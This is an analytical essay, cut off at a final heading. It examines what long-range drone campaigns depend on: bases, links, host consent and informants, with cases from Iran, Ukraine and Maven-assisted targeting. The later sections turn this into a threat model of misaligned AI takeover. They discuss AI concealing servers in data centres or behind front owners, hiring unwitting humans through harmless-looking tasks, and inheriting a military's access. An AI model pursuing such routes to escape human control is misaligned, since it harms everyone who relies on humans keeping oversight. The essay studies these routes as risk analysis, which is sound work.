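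But drones also attacked air defences. Analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute examined more than 35 Central Command videos and concluded that drones had helped destroy at least three radars and several kinds of missile launcher, including what was probably the Khordad-15, one of Iran's more modern systems. The videos show that a slow drone can sometimes beat a modern launcher, but because the military chose which ones to release, they can't show how often the drones failed or what losses the successes involved.

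This is consistent with Calcara and colleagues' argument, since the Reapers had a great deal of support. Fighters and bombers were attacking the same defences, and the Americans had local control of the air. The 2026 war therefore supports their point about expensive support quite strongly. It provides less evidence about electronic warfare. Two of the videos show strikes on what look like Iranian jamming systems, which suggests that jamming didn't protect those systems, but Iran may still have jammed some of the Reapers' links. The war also didn't test whether drones can replace ground troops.

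A weakness of the theory is that it can explain almost any result as another stage in the competition between hiders and finders. If Reapers had flown over Iran for months without help and with almost no losses, that would have been strong evidence against the theory, but nothing like that happened.

One prediction from the other camp held up better. Calcara and colleagues cite T. X. Hammes, who expected small, cheap weapons to let America's opponents threaten its intermediate bases, the ones between the United States and the fighting. On the first day of the war, an Iranian drone attack badly damaged the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. Hammes was right that the bases would be in danger but only partly right about the means, because ballistic missiles, which are neither small nor new, did some of the other damage.

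## Attempts to replace bases, links and informants

Iran's attacks on American airfields gave the United States another reason to want a way to fight without nearby airfields. A Reaper needs an airfield in the region because it is slow and can't refuel in the air, but a different aircraft might not. Satellite links and informants may also be necessary for every distant attacker, or only for a Reaper campaign. Several armed forces have tried to do without at least one of the three.

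### Bombers from Missouri

Early on June 22, 2025, Iranian time, American B-2 stealth bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites after flying from their home base in Missouri. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that seven bombers flew east for 18 hours with little radio contact. The U.S. Air Force's *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites* reports that decoys flew west over the Pacific and that the first B-2 dropped two 30,000-pound "bunker busters" on Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain. In all, the bombers dropped 14 of these bombs on Fordow and Natanz, Iran's biggest enrichment site, according to The War Zone's *B-2 Strikes On Iran*. A submarine also fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan.

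The bombers didn't need a base near Iran, but they were only a small part of the force. More than 125 American aircraft took part, including dozens of tankers, which made about 17 other aircraft for each B-2. Escort and support aircraft joined the bombers once they were over land again. Fighters would need a great deal of refuelling to fly from Missouri to Iran, so the escorts presumably came from somewhere much closer.

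The flight also had to cross other countries. A bomber can pass through the Strait of Gibraltar without Spain's permission, but any route from the Mediterranean to Iran crosses at least one state where it has no such right. The Americans therefore needed either permission to cross or a government that couldn't or wouldn't stop them.

A bomber refueled by tankers can substitute well for a Reaper in carrying out strikes, but very poorly in continuous surveillance. Suppose a B-2 spends one hour over the target on a 37-hour flight. By the formula used earlier for Reapers, one continuous orbit would take 37 B-2s, even if none of them ever needed time on the ground, and the Air Force has about 20.

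The raid could work without an orbit because the target couldn't move. President Obama publicly disclosed Fordow in 2009, and UN inspectors visited it soon afterwards. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* describes 15 years of preparation, with hundreds of test shots and many full-scale drops on realistic targets. Such long preparation would be useless against a man who changes houses every week.

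The effect of the bombs is less clear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they had "devastated" Iran's nuclear programme, and General Caine cited early assessments of "extremely severe damage". *Satellites show damage to Iran's nuclear program* (Brumfiel and Hurt, 2025) quotes a more sceptical expert, Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, who called the bombing "a really incomplete strike" because some important things hadn't been hit. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the underground halls at Natanz were probably "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether", but Israel had bombed Natanz too. Part of the uncertainty comes from distance, because satellite photographs show where a bomb went in but not what it did nearly 300 feet down, and the Americans had nobody who could inspect the damage in person.

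### Launch sites inside the target country

Ukraine and Israel took the opposite approach in the same month. Each launched weapons from inside the country it was attacking, which cut the distance to almost nothing, and neither asked a host government for permission.

On June 1, 2025, in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, small drones took off from trucks near several Russian air bases and attacked the bombers parked there. One of these bases is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Twelve days later, about 70 people inside Iran fired drones and missiles at air defences and missile launchers just as Israel's air force began its attack. ProPublica based its account of the Israeli operation on interviews with ten unnamed current and former Israeli intelligence officials.

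| | Operation Spiderweb | Israel's teams in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 18 months | more than a year |
| Force | 117 small drones, according to Ukraine | two groups of 14 teams, with four to six people in each team |
| Claimed result | 41 aircraft hit | every air defence battery assigned to the teams destroyed |
| Other accounts | American officials: about 20 aircraft hit, about ten of them destroyed | Iranian media: the attackers missed their targets and fled |

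The Ukrainian claim is twice the American estimate. Some of the gap may come from how each side counted lightly damaged aircraft, but Ukraine also had an obvious interest in reporting a high number. Jorge and Alfaro, in *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive*, also note that the count of bombers depends on the source, and they turn to satellite images for firmer evidence. There is no comparable independent count for the Israeli teams.

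In Boulding's terms, both countries opened a forward base next to the target, which made the weapon's range almost irrelevant. A drone that can fly only a few kilometres can destroy a bomber in Siberia if somebody first drives the drone within range.

The operation required many people and put its agents in danger. Israel's 28 teams had between 112 and 168 members, roughly the staff of a Reaper orbit, not counting the agents who looked after the equipment or the Israelis who directed the operation from abroad. Most of the people behind a Reaper are in little danger, whereas Iran executes those it catches spying. According to the officials, all the agents were Iranians or citizens of third countries. One of them, whom ProPublica calls S.T., hated the government because a militia had tortured him as a student. Israel found and recruited him through human contacts, which drones and satellites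 could not have replaced. A relative living abroad gave his name to an Israeli spy, and Israel persuaded him by arranging medical treatment for a family member.

The officials call the teams' attacks pivotal and say that Israel's air force then bombed Iran for 11 days without losing a plane. Israeli analysts believe that a strike on one missile launcher made Iran delay its retaliation, because its commanders feared more attacks from within. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) says that covert attacks on launchers near Tehran, reportedly from a secret drone base, had probably hampered Iran's response. But Israeli airstrikes had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence in October 2024, so it's hard to say how the bombing would have gone without the teams.

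Israel had come even closer to purely remote killing in 2020, when it shot one of Iran's leading nuclear physicists with a remotely operated machine gun by the road near his weekend house. Facial recognition software helped the operators. But agents in Iran had to put the gun there, and somebody had to know which road he would take.

Hidden launch sites are also hard to use twice. Ukraine said its people had left Russia before the attack, so it would have had to start again with new people. After the June war, Iran's Revolutionary Guards began a hunt for Israeli agents. New Lines Magazine's *Why the U.S.-Israel Intelligence Campaign Matters* says the hunt no doubt caught some innocent people as well. A drone that destroys itself on impact also can't circle over a town for weeks. These operations did without airfields and host consent for a night or two, but depended on human sources even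 more than the Reaper campaigns did.

### Drones that can fly without a link

A drone's link lets a pilot steer and lets a person decide what to hit. Software can now do some of the steering, for example by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground, but take-offs and landings controlled by satellite still depend on the link.

The war in Ukraine made this urgent because both sides jam radio signals. Most of the small attack drones there rely on a radio link, which often fails in the last seconds as the drone descends towards its target. One remedy is to have the pilot pick the target while the picture is still good and then let software keep the drone on it. Ukrainian developers have claimed that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%, which would cut the number needed per hit from about seven to fewer than two. The figures come from people who make or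 use the equipment, but an improvement is believable because the software takes over when the link is at its worst.

Letting the drone choose its own targets is much harder. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) and its sister site Air Force Times compare this with Pentagon data on Maven, an American system that recognises objects in imagery. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its score fell below 30%. The data come from a 2024 report, and newer versions of Maven may well be better.

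An accuracy of 60% is too low for a drone that nobody is watching. Suppose the drone flies over 100 vehicles, ten of them military, and classifies 60% of each kind correctly. It will flag six military vehicles and 36 civilian ones, so only one flagged vehicle in seven is a proper target. At the human rate of 84%, more than one in three would be. Real errors are more varied, since software may also mistake one kind of tank for another. The mix of vehicles matters at least as much as the accuracy. Close to the front line in Ukraine, almost every vehicle is military, and a mistake usually just wastes a drone. The same software would be very dangerous in a city like Kabul, where most vehicles are civilian.

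A drone that flies to coordinates set before launch needs no link. Russia has launched large numbers of cheap one-way drones this way at Ukrainian cities and power stations. Like the B-2 raid, this method can hit a fixed location but not a person who has left it.

When Ukraine uses a satellite link, it usually depends on Starlink, an internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. In early 2026, after the Russians had been putting Starlink terminals on some of their drones, SpaceX restricted the service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Ukrainian officials said this cut off Russian units along the front.

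These episodes resemble the German worries about Ramstein, except that a company takes the place of the host government. Starlink gives a poor country a link that once required having its own military satellites, but Starlink's owner can decide where it works and for whom. The Pentagon has usually had less trouble with satellite companies, as with Intelsat in 2009, but it is a far richer customer than Ukraine.

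### What Maven does, and what it needs

The last dependency is information about the target. The Pentagon began Project Maven because it had more surveillance video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir took over.

The Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. Military Times reports that the system includes Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

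The war with Iran was Maven's biggest test. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By comparison, the Pentagon study of Yemen had found that approval alone took a median of five weeks per target.

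It is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets the software found. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the fixed sites came from a list that thousands of people had compiled over decades. His sources said that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets. According to other reports, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts are compatible if much of the software's work was picking and ranking entries from an existing list.

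By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the targets on the list "had been mostly exhausted". But the war continued, and Iran was still attacking American forces in November.

This is what one would expect if AI speeds up analysis much more than it speeds up the collection of new information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a military knows of 12,000 targets and its sources find 50 more each day. If it attacks 100 a day, the list lasts 240 days. If software lets it attack 450 a day, the list runs out in 30 days, and from then on it can attack only the 50 new ones each day. Either way, it has hit 24,000 targets by day 240, because in the long run the pace of attacks depends on how quickly its sources find new targets. Speed still has value, because an enemy who loses 13,500 targets in a month has less time to hide or move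 the rest.

Maven also cannot work without footage collected earlier. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, which American aircraft had collected over years of flights from nearby bases. A military that gives up its bases could keep the trained software, but the training footage would gradually go out of date, and the software would have less new video to search.

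Recognition software can detect a vehicle without identifying the people in it, as an early strike in Syria illustrates. In October 2019, while American commandos raided the hiding place of the Islamic State's leader in the village of Barisha, most of the surveillance aircraft were watching his compound. By Shabibi's account, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human analysts had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who later told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody knew who was in it. An informant in the village might have been able to identify the men.

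AI can also add false information. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report, produced using AI, that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026. The report described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning a response. Paid informants can invent stories too, but officers have long experience of doubting them.

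The software also made the military dependent on a new supplier. Hours before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) explains that the military used it in the attack anyway because replacing it would take months. The Americans had left the airfield at Shamsi in 15 days, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was still preparing to finish the move away from Anthropic in September.

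### The school at Minab

The best-documented American strike on an outdated target happened on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, when at least one Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200, and most were children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The building had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, and the school had its own website.

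The United States already had information that could have saved the school. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the remark never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Others reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* traces part of the problem to the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

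Haste was another factor. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform had warned that some of the intelligence was old and needed checking, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises a Bloomberg report whose sources said that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Reviewing 1,000 targets for one hour each would take 125 people a full eight-hour day.

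Accounts differ on how much blame belongs to AI. Albergotti's sources blamed people, who built and maintained the list. They think AI would probably have caught the mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Matviyuk also thought the attack looked like an ordinary strike on bad coordinates. Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to point out stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault, but after the strike it built new tools to look for this sort of error.

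It seems most likely that the software made it easier to attack old entries quickly and gave people false confidence that something had checked the entries, rather than that it invented the target or malfunctioned.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon still hasn't published them. Larry Lewis, who had earlier studied civilian deaths from drones in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing practice can lead to the same error faster.

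Minab is also the best argument for AI in targeting. The analyst had already noticed the change, so the Americans needed someone or something to connect a remark in one system with an entry in another, rather than another drone or informant. Software can make such connections well. Software would not have helped the men at Barisha, because no database held their names. It also would not have been enough at Minab if officials had ignored its warnings as they reportedly ignored the earlier ones.

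### Who can wage drone war

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli disputed the common belief that drones would spread easily because they are cheap. They argued that owning a drone is not enough to be able to fight with it, much as owning a train is of little use without a railway.

According to *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (The Diplomat, 2016), a single high-end drone such as a Reaper or the larger Global Hawk needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and a military satellite programme costs billions of dollars. The staffing figure is well above the Air Force's 170 or so per orbit, so it probably counts more kinds of work. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), by the same writers, added that most countries had no communications satellites and so couldn't operate drones much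 beyond 100 km. It concluded that only the richest and most advanced states would field drones that could shift the balance of military power.

Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann put less weight on infrastructure in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, also published in 2016. Almost a dozen states already had armed drones and more were trying to get them. But Horowitz and his co-authors expected drones to matter little in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down, and to be useful mainly against terrorists and domestic opponents.

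The two sides were closer than this suggests. The Gillis cited the other paper as support for their own prediction, and both papers were meant to calm fears that drones would transform war. They disagreed mostly about why this wouldn't happen. The Gillis thought few states could wage drone warfare at all, while Horowitz and colleagues thought many could have armed drones but would gain little from them against a capable enemy.

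The Gillis' forecast about who would use drones has held up poorly. They wrote that drone strikes would not proliferate, and gave Turkey as an example of a country that had failed to build its own Predator. Turkey soon built one, the Bayraktar TB2, and has sold it to more than 30 countries. The Gillis also thought that poorly funded groups would do better with mortars and car bombs than with drones. Since 2022, soldiers in Ukraine have used small drones that cost a few hundred dollars to destroy tanks worth millions.

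Horowitz and colleagues were closer to the mark on the Reaper, given how many the Houthis and Iran have shot down. But they too underestimated what drones could do in a war between states. Small drones now make it dangerous for either army to move in the open within many kilometres of the Ukrainian front. Air defence missiles are poorly suited to stopping them because each missile costs far more than the drone. The paper's claim that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" has held up in the narrow sense that neither side has won. However, the paper was about the drones of 2016, which were mostly larger and far fewer.

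The infrastructure argument has lasted better for force at long range. Ukraine's small drones work because their pilots are usually within a short drive of the front, in their own country, with an army around them to supply new drones and locate the enemy. For longer distances, Ukraine has relied on a satellite network that somebody else paid for and on people who could get close to Russian airfields. Cheap one-way drones can now hit distant targets without any of this, which is an exception to the Gillis' rule, but only when the targets are stationary. Finding and following one person in a distant country still requires much the same things the Gillis described in 2016.

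## What the drone record implies for an AI using force at a distance

Maintainers, host governments and informants could all stop helping a Reaper campaign, however powerful the country that ran it. An AI that tried to use force might have the same weakness. This matters to people who study misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some of them think it could take control of the world from humanity. A common objection is that software has no body. The drone campaigns are useful evidence on this because pilots in Nevada used force in Afghanistan without being there.

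Holden Karnofsky answered the objection at length in 2022, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes is his blog). He doesn't assume that AI will become far more intelligent than people. He imagines a system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer, which is a fair description of a Reaper's mission crew. In his account the danger comes from numbers. He supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ computer operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide

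10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of work. That is roughly 300 million years, so they could run about 300 million copies for a year, or over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. The inputs come from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and are very rough. Karnofsky's figure for running one copy, for example, is a tenth of her central estimate.

Even 300 million remote workers can't change a tyre. The Guardian's chart of a drone orbit had just over 200 people, 55 of whom maintained the aircraft at the airfield. If AI did all the other jobs, the number of orbits would be

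*N* = min(*S*/145, *H*/55)

where *S* is the number of AI workers and *H* the number of maintainers. With 300 million AI workers and 5,500 maintainers, there is enough remote labour for two million orbits but enough maintenance for only 100. More copies of the software would add nothing until somebody found more maintainers. The formula is too rigid, since good instructions might let each maintainer look after more aircraft, but it explains why a huge advantage in remote work doesn't automatically become an advantage in force.

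### The argument and its nearest relative

The case for taking some comfort from this runs as follows:

1. The United States was far stronger than the groups it attacked, yet it still needed machines near the target, working links, other people's permission and local knowledge.
2. It needed these things because it was using physical force at a distance, and not because of American law or politics.
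3. A misaligned AI would need counterparts to them.
4. The people who supply them could refuse, defect or cut them off.
5. This dependence therefore limits an AI takeover, at least for a time.

Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes a related conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His three-person team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for a counterexample. They found that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and carry on without people afterwards. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible.

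Causing human extinction is harder than taking over. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if everyone is "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". An AI that ruled over people could keep using their labour instead of having to manage without them, so RAND's list probably overstates what a takeover requires.

The claim about American needs holds best for long campaigns against people who move around. B-2s bombed Fordow without a base near Iran, and the CIA carried out 50 strikes in Pakistan in 2012 despite public demands to stop. The killing of Zawahiri suggests that a single strike can succeed after most local support has gone. So a distant attacker doesn't need all four things for every attack. But when the Americans lost one, they usually became slower, saw less, or had to choose targets that stayed in one place.

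### How much of the work served to protect civilians

Some of the needs are physical and don't depend on law. A Reaper burns fuel whatever its owner's values are, and its satellite signals can't travel faster than light.

The United States asked its hosts for permission partly because it wanted to stay on good terms with them, and an AI without that concern could skip the request. But it would then have to prevent the host from blocking the runway, cutting the cable or shooting at the aircraft. Iran and the Houthis didn't consent to American flights, and together they brought down dozens of Reapers. An attacker therefore needs either permission or enough force to operate without it, and that force requires a lot of resources.

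The objection is strongest on local knowledge. American crews did much of their watching to avoid killing bystanders. They waited almost four hours to strike Objective Rhodes after identifying him, and Kurilla's 12 sensors on a single target were partly for spotting civilians. An attacker that didn't care how many bystanders it killed could skip these precautions.

The time saved might be less than it sounds. In Yemen and Somalia, the early intelligence work on a target took a median of 4.8 years. Adding the medians for approval and final tracking gives a rough total of 5.5 years, of which the early work makes up 87%. An attacker that skipped approval and tracking would save only the other 13%, though it could save more if part of the early work went into building a case that lawyers would accept. Even so, somebody had to learn that Rhodes existed and what he did for al-Qaeda, and a Yemeni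 intelligence service supplied that information.

An indifferent attacker can also use more explosives to make up for knowing less. Suppose a phone's signal places a man somewhere among 40 houses. A careful crew would wait until he came out, then fire one missile. An indifferent attacker could hit all 40 houses, using the full load of five Reapers. Attacking 100 such men this way would take 4,000 missiles. If someone else was carrying the phone, the attacker would destroy a neighbourhood and miss its target. Russia has spent years attacking Ukrainian cities with large numbers of cheap drones that don't identify anyone, and it hasn't won the war.

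The objection is strongest for an AI that aims to kill everybody, because it wouldn't need to know who anyone is. Vermeer's team studied this case, looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They judged that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, but they couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens or climate change. With pathogens, the main difficulty was killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Communities would also isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

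An attacker would then have to find scattered people hiding in remote places, much as the Americans had to in Waziristan. An attacker indifferent to civilian deaths can therefore do without local knowledge more easily at the beginning than when looking for the last survivors. It wouldn't have to find anyone if it caused extreme climate change, which the team thought could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. But to do that, an AI would first have to direct industrial production on a huge scale without international monitors noticing. These obstacles are some reassurance about extinction but hardly any about a disaster that kills most people.

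### Software that is already near the target

Boulding's gradient is almost flat for software. A program can be copied intact from Nevada to a computer in Kandahar, a trip a Reaper couldn't make. Once the program is running there, it no longer needs a relay in Germany. If the computer is inside a vehicle or a robot, the attacker also has a machine near the target.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) notes that millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. It warns that these could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

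How serious this is depends on what the machines can do. A computer near the target can replace the crew in Nevada, but most everyday machines are good at one job and couldn't load a missile or mend an engine. The RAND paper identifies robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power as the greatest concern. Onboard computing matters because the owner can disconnect a robot whose software runs in a distant data centre, but a robot that carries its own software can keep going without a link, like a drone on autopilot.

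The same paper says engineers still have many problems to solve before large AI models can control robots in practical use. It predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and argues that ordinary security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly.

The four American needs have fairly close counterparts, but each has a possible substitute:

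| In the drone campaigns | Counterpart for an AI | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, airfields and maintainers | Robots, vehicles or hired people, with power and repairs | Machines that their owners already maintain for other reasons |
| Satellites and cables | Network connections to those machines | Software that runs on board |
| Consent of host governments | Continued use of servers, accounts and buildings | Human allies who own them, or concealment |
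| Informants and intercepted phones | Information about people and places | Phones, cameras and records that are already online |

The need for servers looks the hardest to escape. An AI's home base is a set of computers, and other people own the buildings and sell the power. Karnofsky accepts that this is a weakness, because people who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. He therefore thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. Human allies might own it on paper, or the AIs might hide inside a company's own data centres.

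The lease to Abu Dhabi similarly disguised American use of the airfield at Shamsi for about ten years. This suggests that a false owner can protect a base for a long time, even when many people suspect the truth. But once Pakistan's government had a strong enough reason to close Shamsi, the Americans had to leave.

Karnofsky replies that AIs could spread themselves over many sites, so that losing one would matter less. The Americans did much the same with their bases, which worked well as long as other hosts were willing. It should work better for software, since a copy needs no runway and could run in any country with electricity and a network connection. His reply is strongest if governments are slow and divided in their response, and weaker if they agree to inspect large data centres, because the large amounts of hardware and power that 300 million copies need are hard to conceal.

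### People who help without knowing whom they serve

People helped the American campaigns for money, for reasons of their own, or because someone had misled them. An AI might be able to recruit people in all three ways. Some direct evidence on payment has come since early 2026 from RentAHuman, a website where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can hire people.

Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes AI agents offering people jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more. Semafor connects this practice with an old warning by AI safety activists that a program without a body could pay people to act for it.

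Two studies have tried to measure who is hiring on the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the listings that were public on February 20. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman.

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Possible AI requesters | 99, posted through channels meant for software | 72, labelled as an agent or bot |
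| Why this is uncertain | People can use the same channels, and software can use the ordinary website | Users or the platform choose the labels |
| Cancelled listings | 50 | 404 |

Neither study shows how many AIs were hiring people on their own initiative. The 72 listings in May came from only 20 displayed names. The two rival sites that YeckehZaare checked were nearly empty in both May and August, so there is also little sign of a wider market. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions "live deployments" that include an AI-managed laundromat, but this is the company's own description. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, argues that researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and at other times before generalising from them.

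Willing people seem plentiful. The 303 listings in February had attracted almost 51,000 applications. Applicants had no reliable way to tell who was hiring, because the site marked 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including all 99 that had used software channels.

Hiring people is easier than getting the work done, however. A reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing in that time. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures suggest that workers had filled about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer, or 2.4%. (Their paper gives 97.4% as the share of listings that were at least partly filled, but that can't be right, because it also counts 168 as open and 50 as cancelled.)

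A distant employer also can't see what its workers are doing. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37% of listings asked for a photograph as proof and 31% for something that identified the worker. A photograph has some of the same limits as a drone's video. It can show a delivered parcel, but not whether the worker opened it on the way or told anyone about the job. Even with trained officers and years of experience, the CIA lost seven of its people at Khost to a false informant.

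The bigger question is how many people a campaign needs. Suppose that an AI asks strangers for help one at a time. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting the request to someone who acts on it, and the rest ignore it. The chance of getting one helper before anybody reports it is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

but the chance of getting 50 helpers is (10/11)⁵⁰, which is under 1%. Now suppose that the request looks harmless, so that only one person in 10,000 reports it. The chance of getting 50 helpers rises to about 95%.

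These numbers are invented, but they suggest that people's freedom to refuse protects them much less if they don't understand what they are helping with. The survey on AI agents also raises this problem, and calls for hiring sites to consider how harmless-looking jobs might combine. But harmless-looking jobs may not be enough for a long campaign of force. Maintainers who keep loading missiles onto aircraft know they are working for a war, even if they are wrong about who is running it.

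Real operations give evidence for both sides. Israel prepared its attack inside Iran for over a year with more than 100 agents and kept it secret. Those agents knew they were working against the Iranian government, and some hated it, which made them more dependable than strangers hired for an afternoon. A report is also useless if nobody acts on it. Before the Khost attack, a Jordanian officer warned the CIA, but nobody passed the warning on.

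### An AI that inherits a state's bases and permissions

A misaligned AI that already works for a government or a large company might not have to recruit anybody, because it starts with whatever access its employer has. The American military used AI to rank targets in Iran while its own people supplied the airfields, communications links, agreements with host countries and intelligence. A misaligned system in that position would have all four without negotiating for them.

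A government that uses such an AI may come to depend on it in turn. The Pentagon found Claude hard to remove when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it, and a government that relies on an AI for planning may hesitate to switch it off in the middle of a war.

An AI that inherits access to a military's weapons would still depend on the people who operate them. Even if it ranks the targets, people approve the strikes, fly the aircraft and load the weapons. If it steered the force towards its own aims, each order would have to look reasonable to everyone who carried it out. That is quite a strong constraint on an AI that tries to turn an army against its own country, because soldiers would probably notice.

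People's power to refuse is a weaker constraint on smaller distortions in a war they already support. The strike on the school at Minab apparently didn't look unreasonable to the people who launched it. When a military attacks 1,000 targets in a day, few of the many people who could refuse have time to find a reason to.

People in power might also remove these checks themselves. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a country. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 essay prompted by one of Anthropic's models, adds that as AI improves, the "minimum viable coalition" for serious political disruption shrinks. With a smaller coalition, fewer people can stop it by refusing. But the essay is mainly about attacks on digital infrastructure, and a group that can disrupt a government's computers still has to get people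 to obey it afterwards.

One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. This is plausible, because the plotters would have put AI in positions where officials or soldiers could once have refused. The same commenter notes that a successful coup would also be evidence against misalignment, because AIs that took over a country and then handed it to the person who had asked for it would seem to be following instructions.

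### Robots and the last maintainers

Robots could weaken the argument more, since they might do the work of people who could refuse to do it. Estimates of when this will happen vary widely. Vermeer and colleagues cite a 2024 judgement by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that widespread use of humanoid robots within a decade "appears increasingly feasible". They also note that AI researchers disagree about when AI will match people at every intellectual task.

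Partial automation reduces dependence on people less than it seems to. If 1,000 robots need 100 people to keep them running, and the robots learn to do 90% of that work, the remaining ten people can still stop them all if their work is essential. The Reaper is a mild example, because satellite landing made the local pilots unnecessary but the drone still can't take off unless someone refuels and repairs it. To become independent, the robots would need to do every essential job, including making spare parts and the machines that make those parts.

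The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's extinction study considered AI unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but found that it could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and decision-making power. The need for maintainers does little to prevent this kind of harm, because machines can keep working for a while after their maintainers leave. After losing 45 Reapers in the Iran war, the Air Force still had enough to last another 15 months at the same rate of loss. A force of robots with a good stock of parts could likewise keep going for some time after people stopped helping, and it might need less time than that to make people help again.

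RAND has also run a crisis exercise in which AI had control of robots, drones, and water and power systems. The scenario assumed this control instead of testing whether an AI could obtain it, so it isn't evidence that such a takeover is feasible. It does suggest that maintainers who refuse to work for an AI might not hold out for long if it controls their water and electricity.

### Killing individuals and controlling a country

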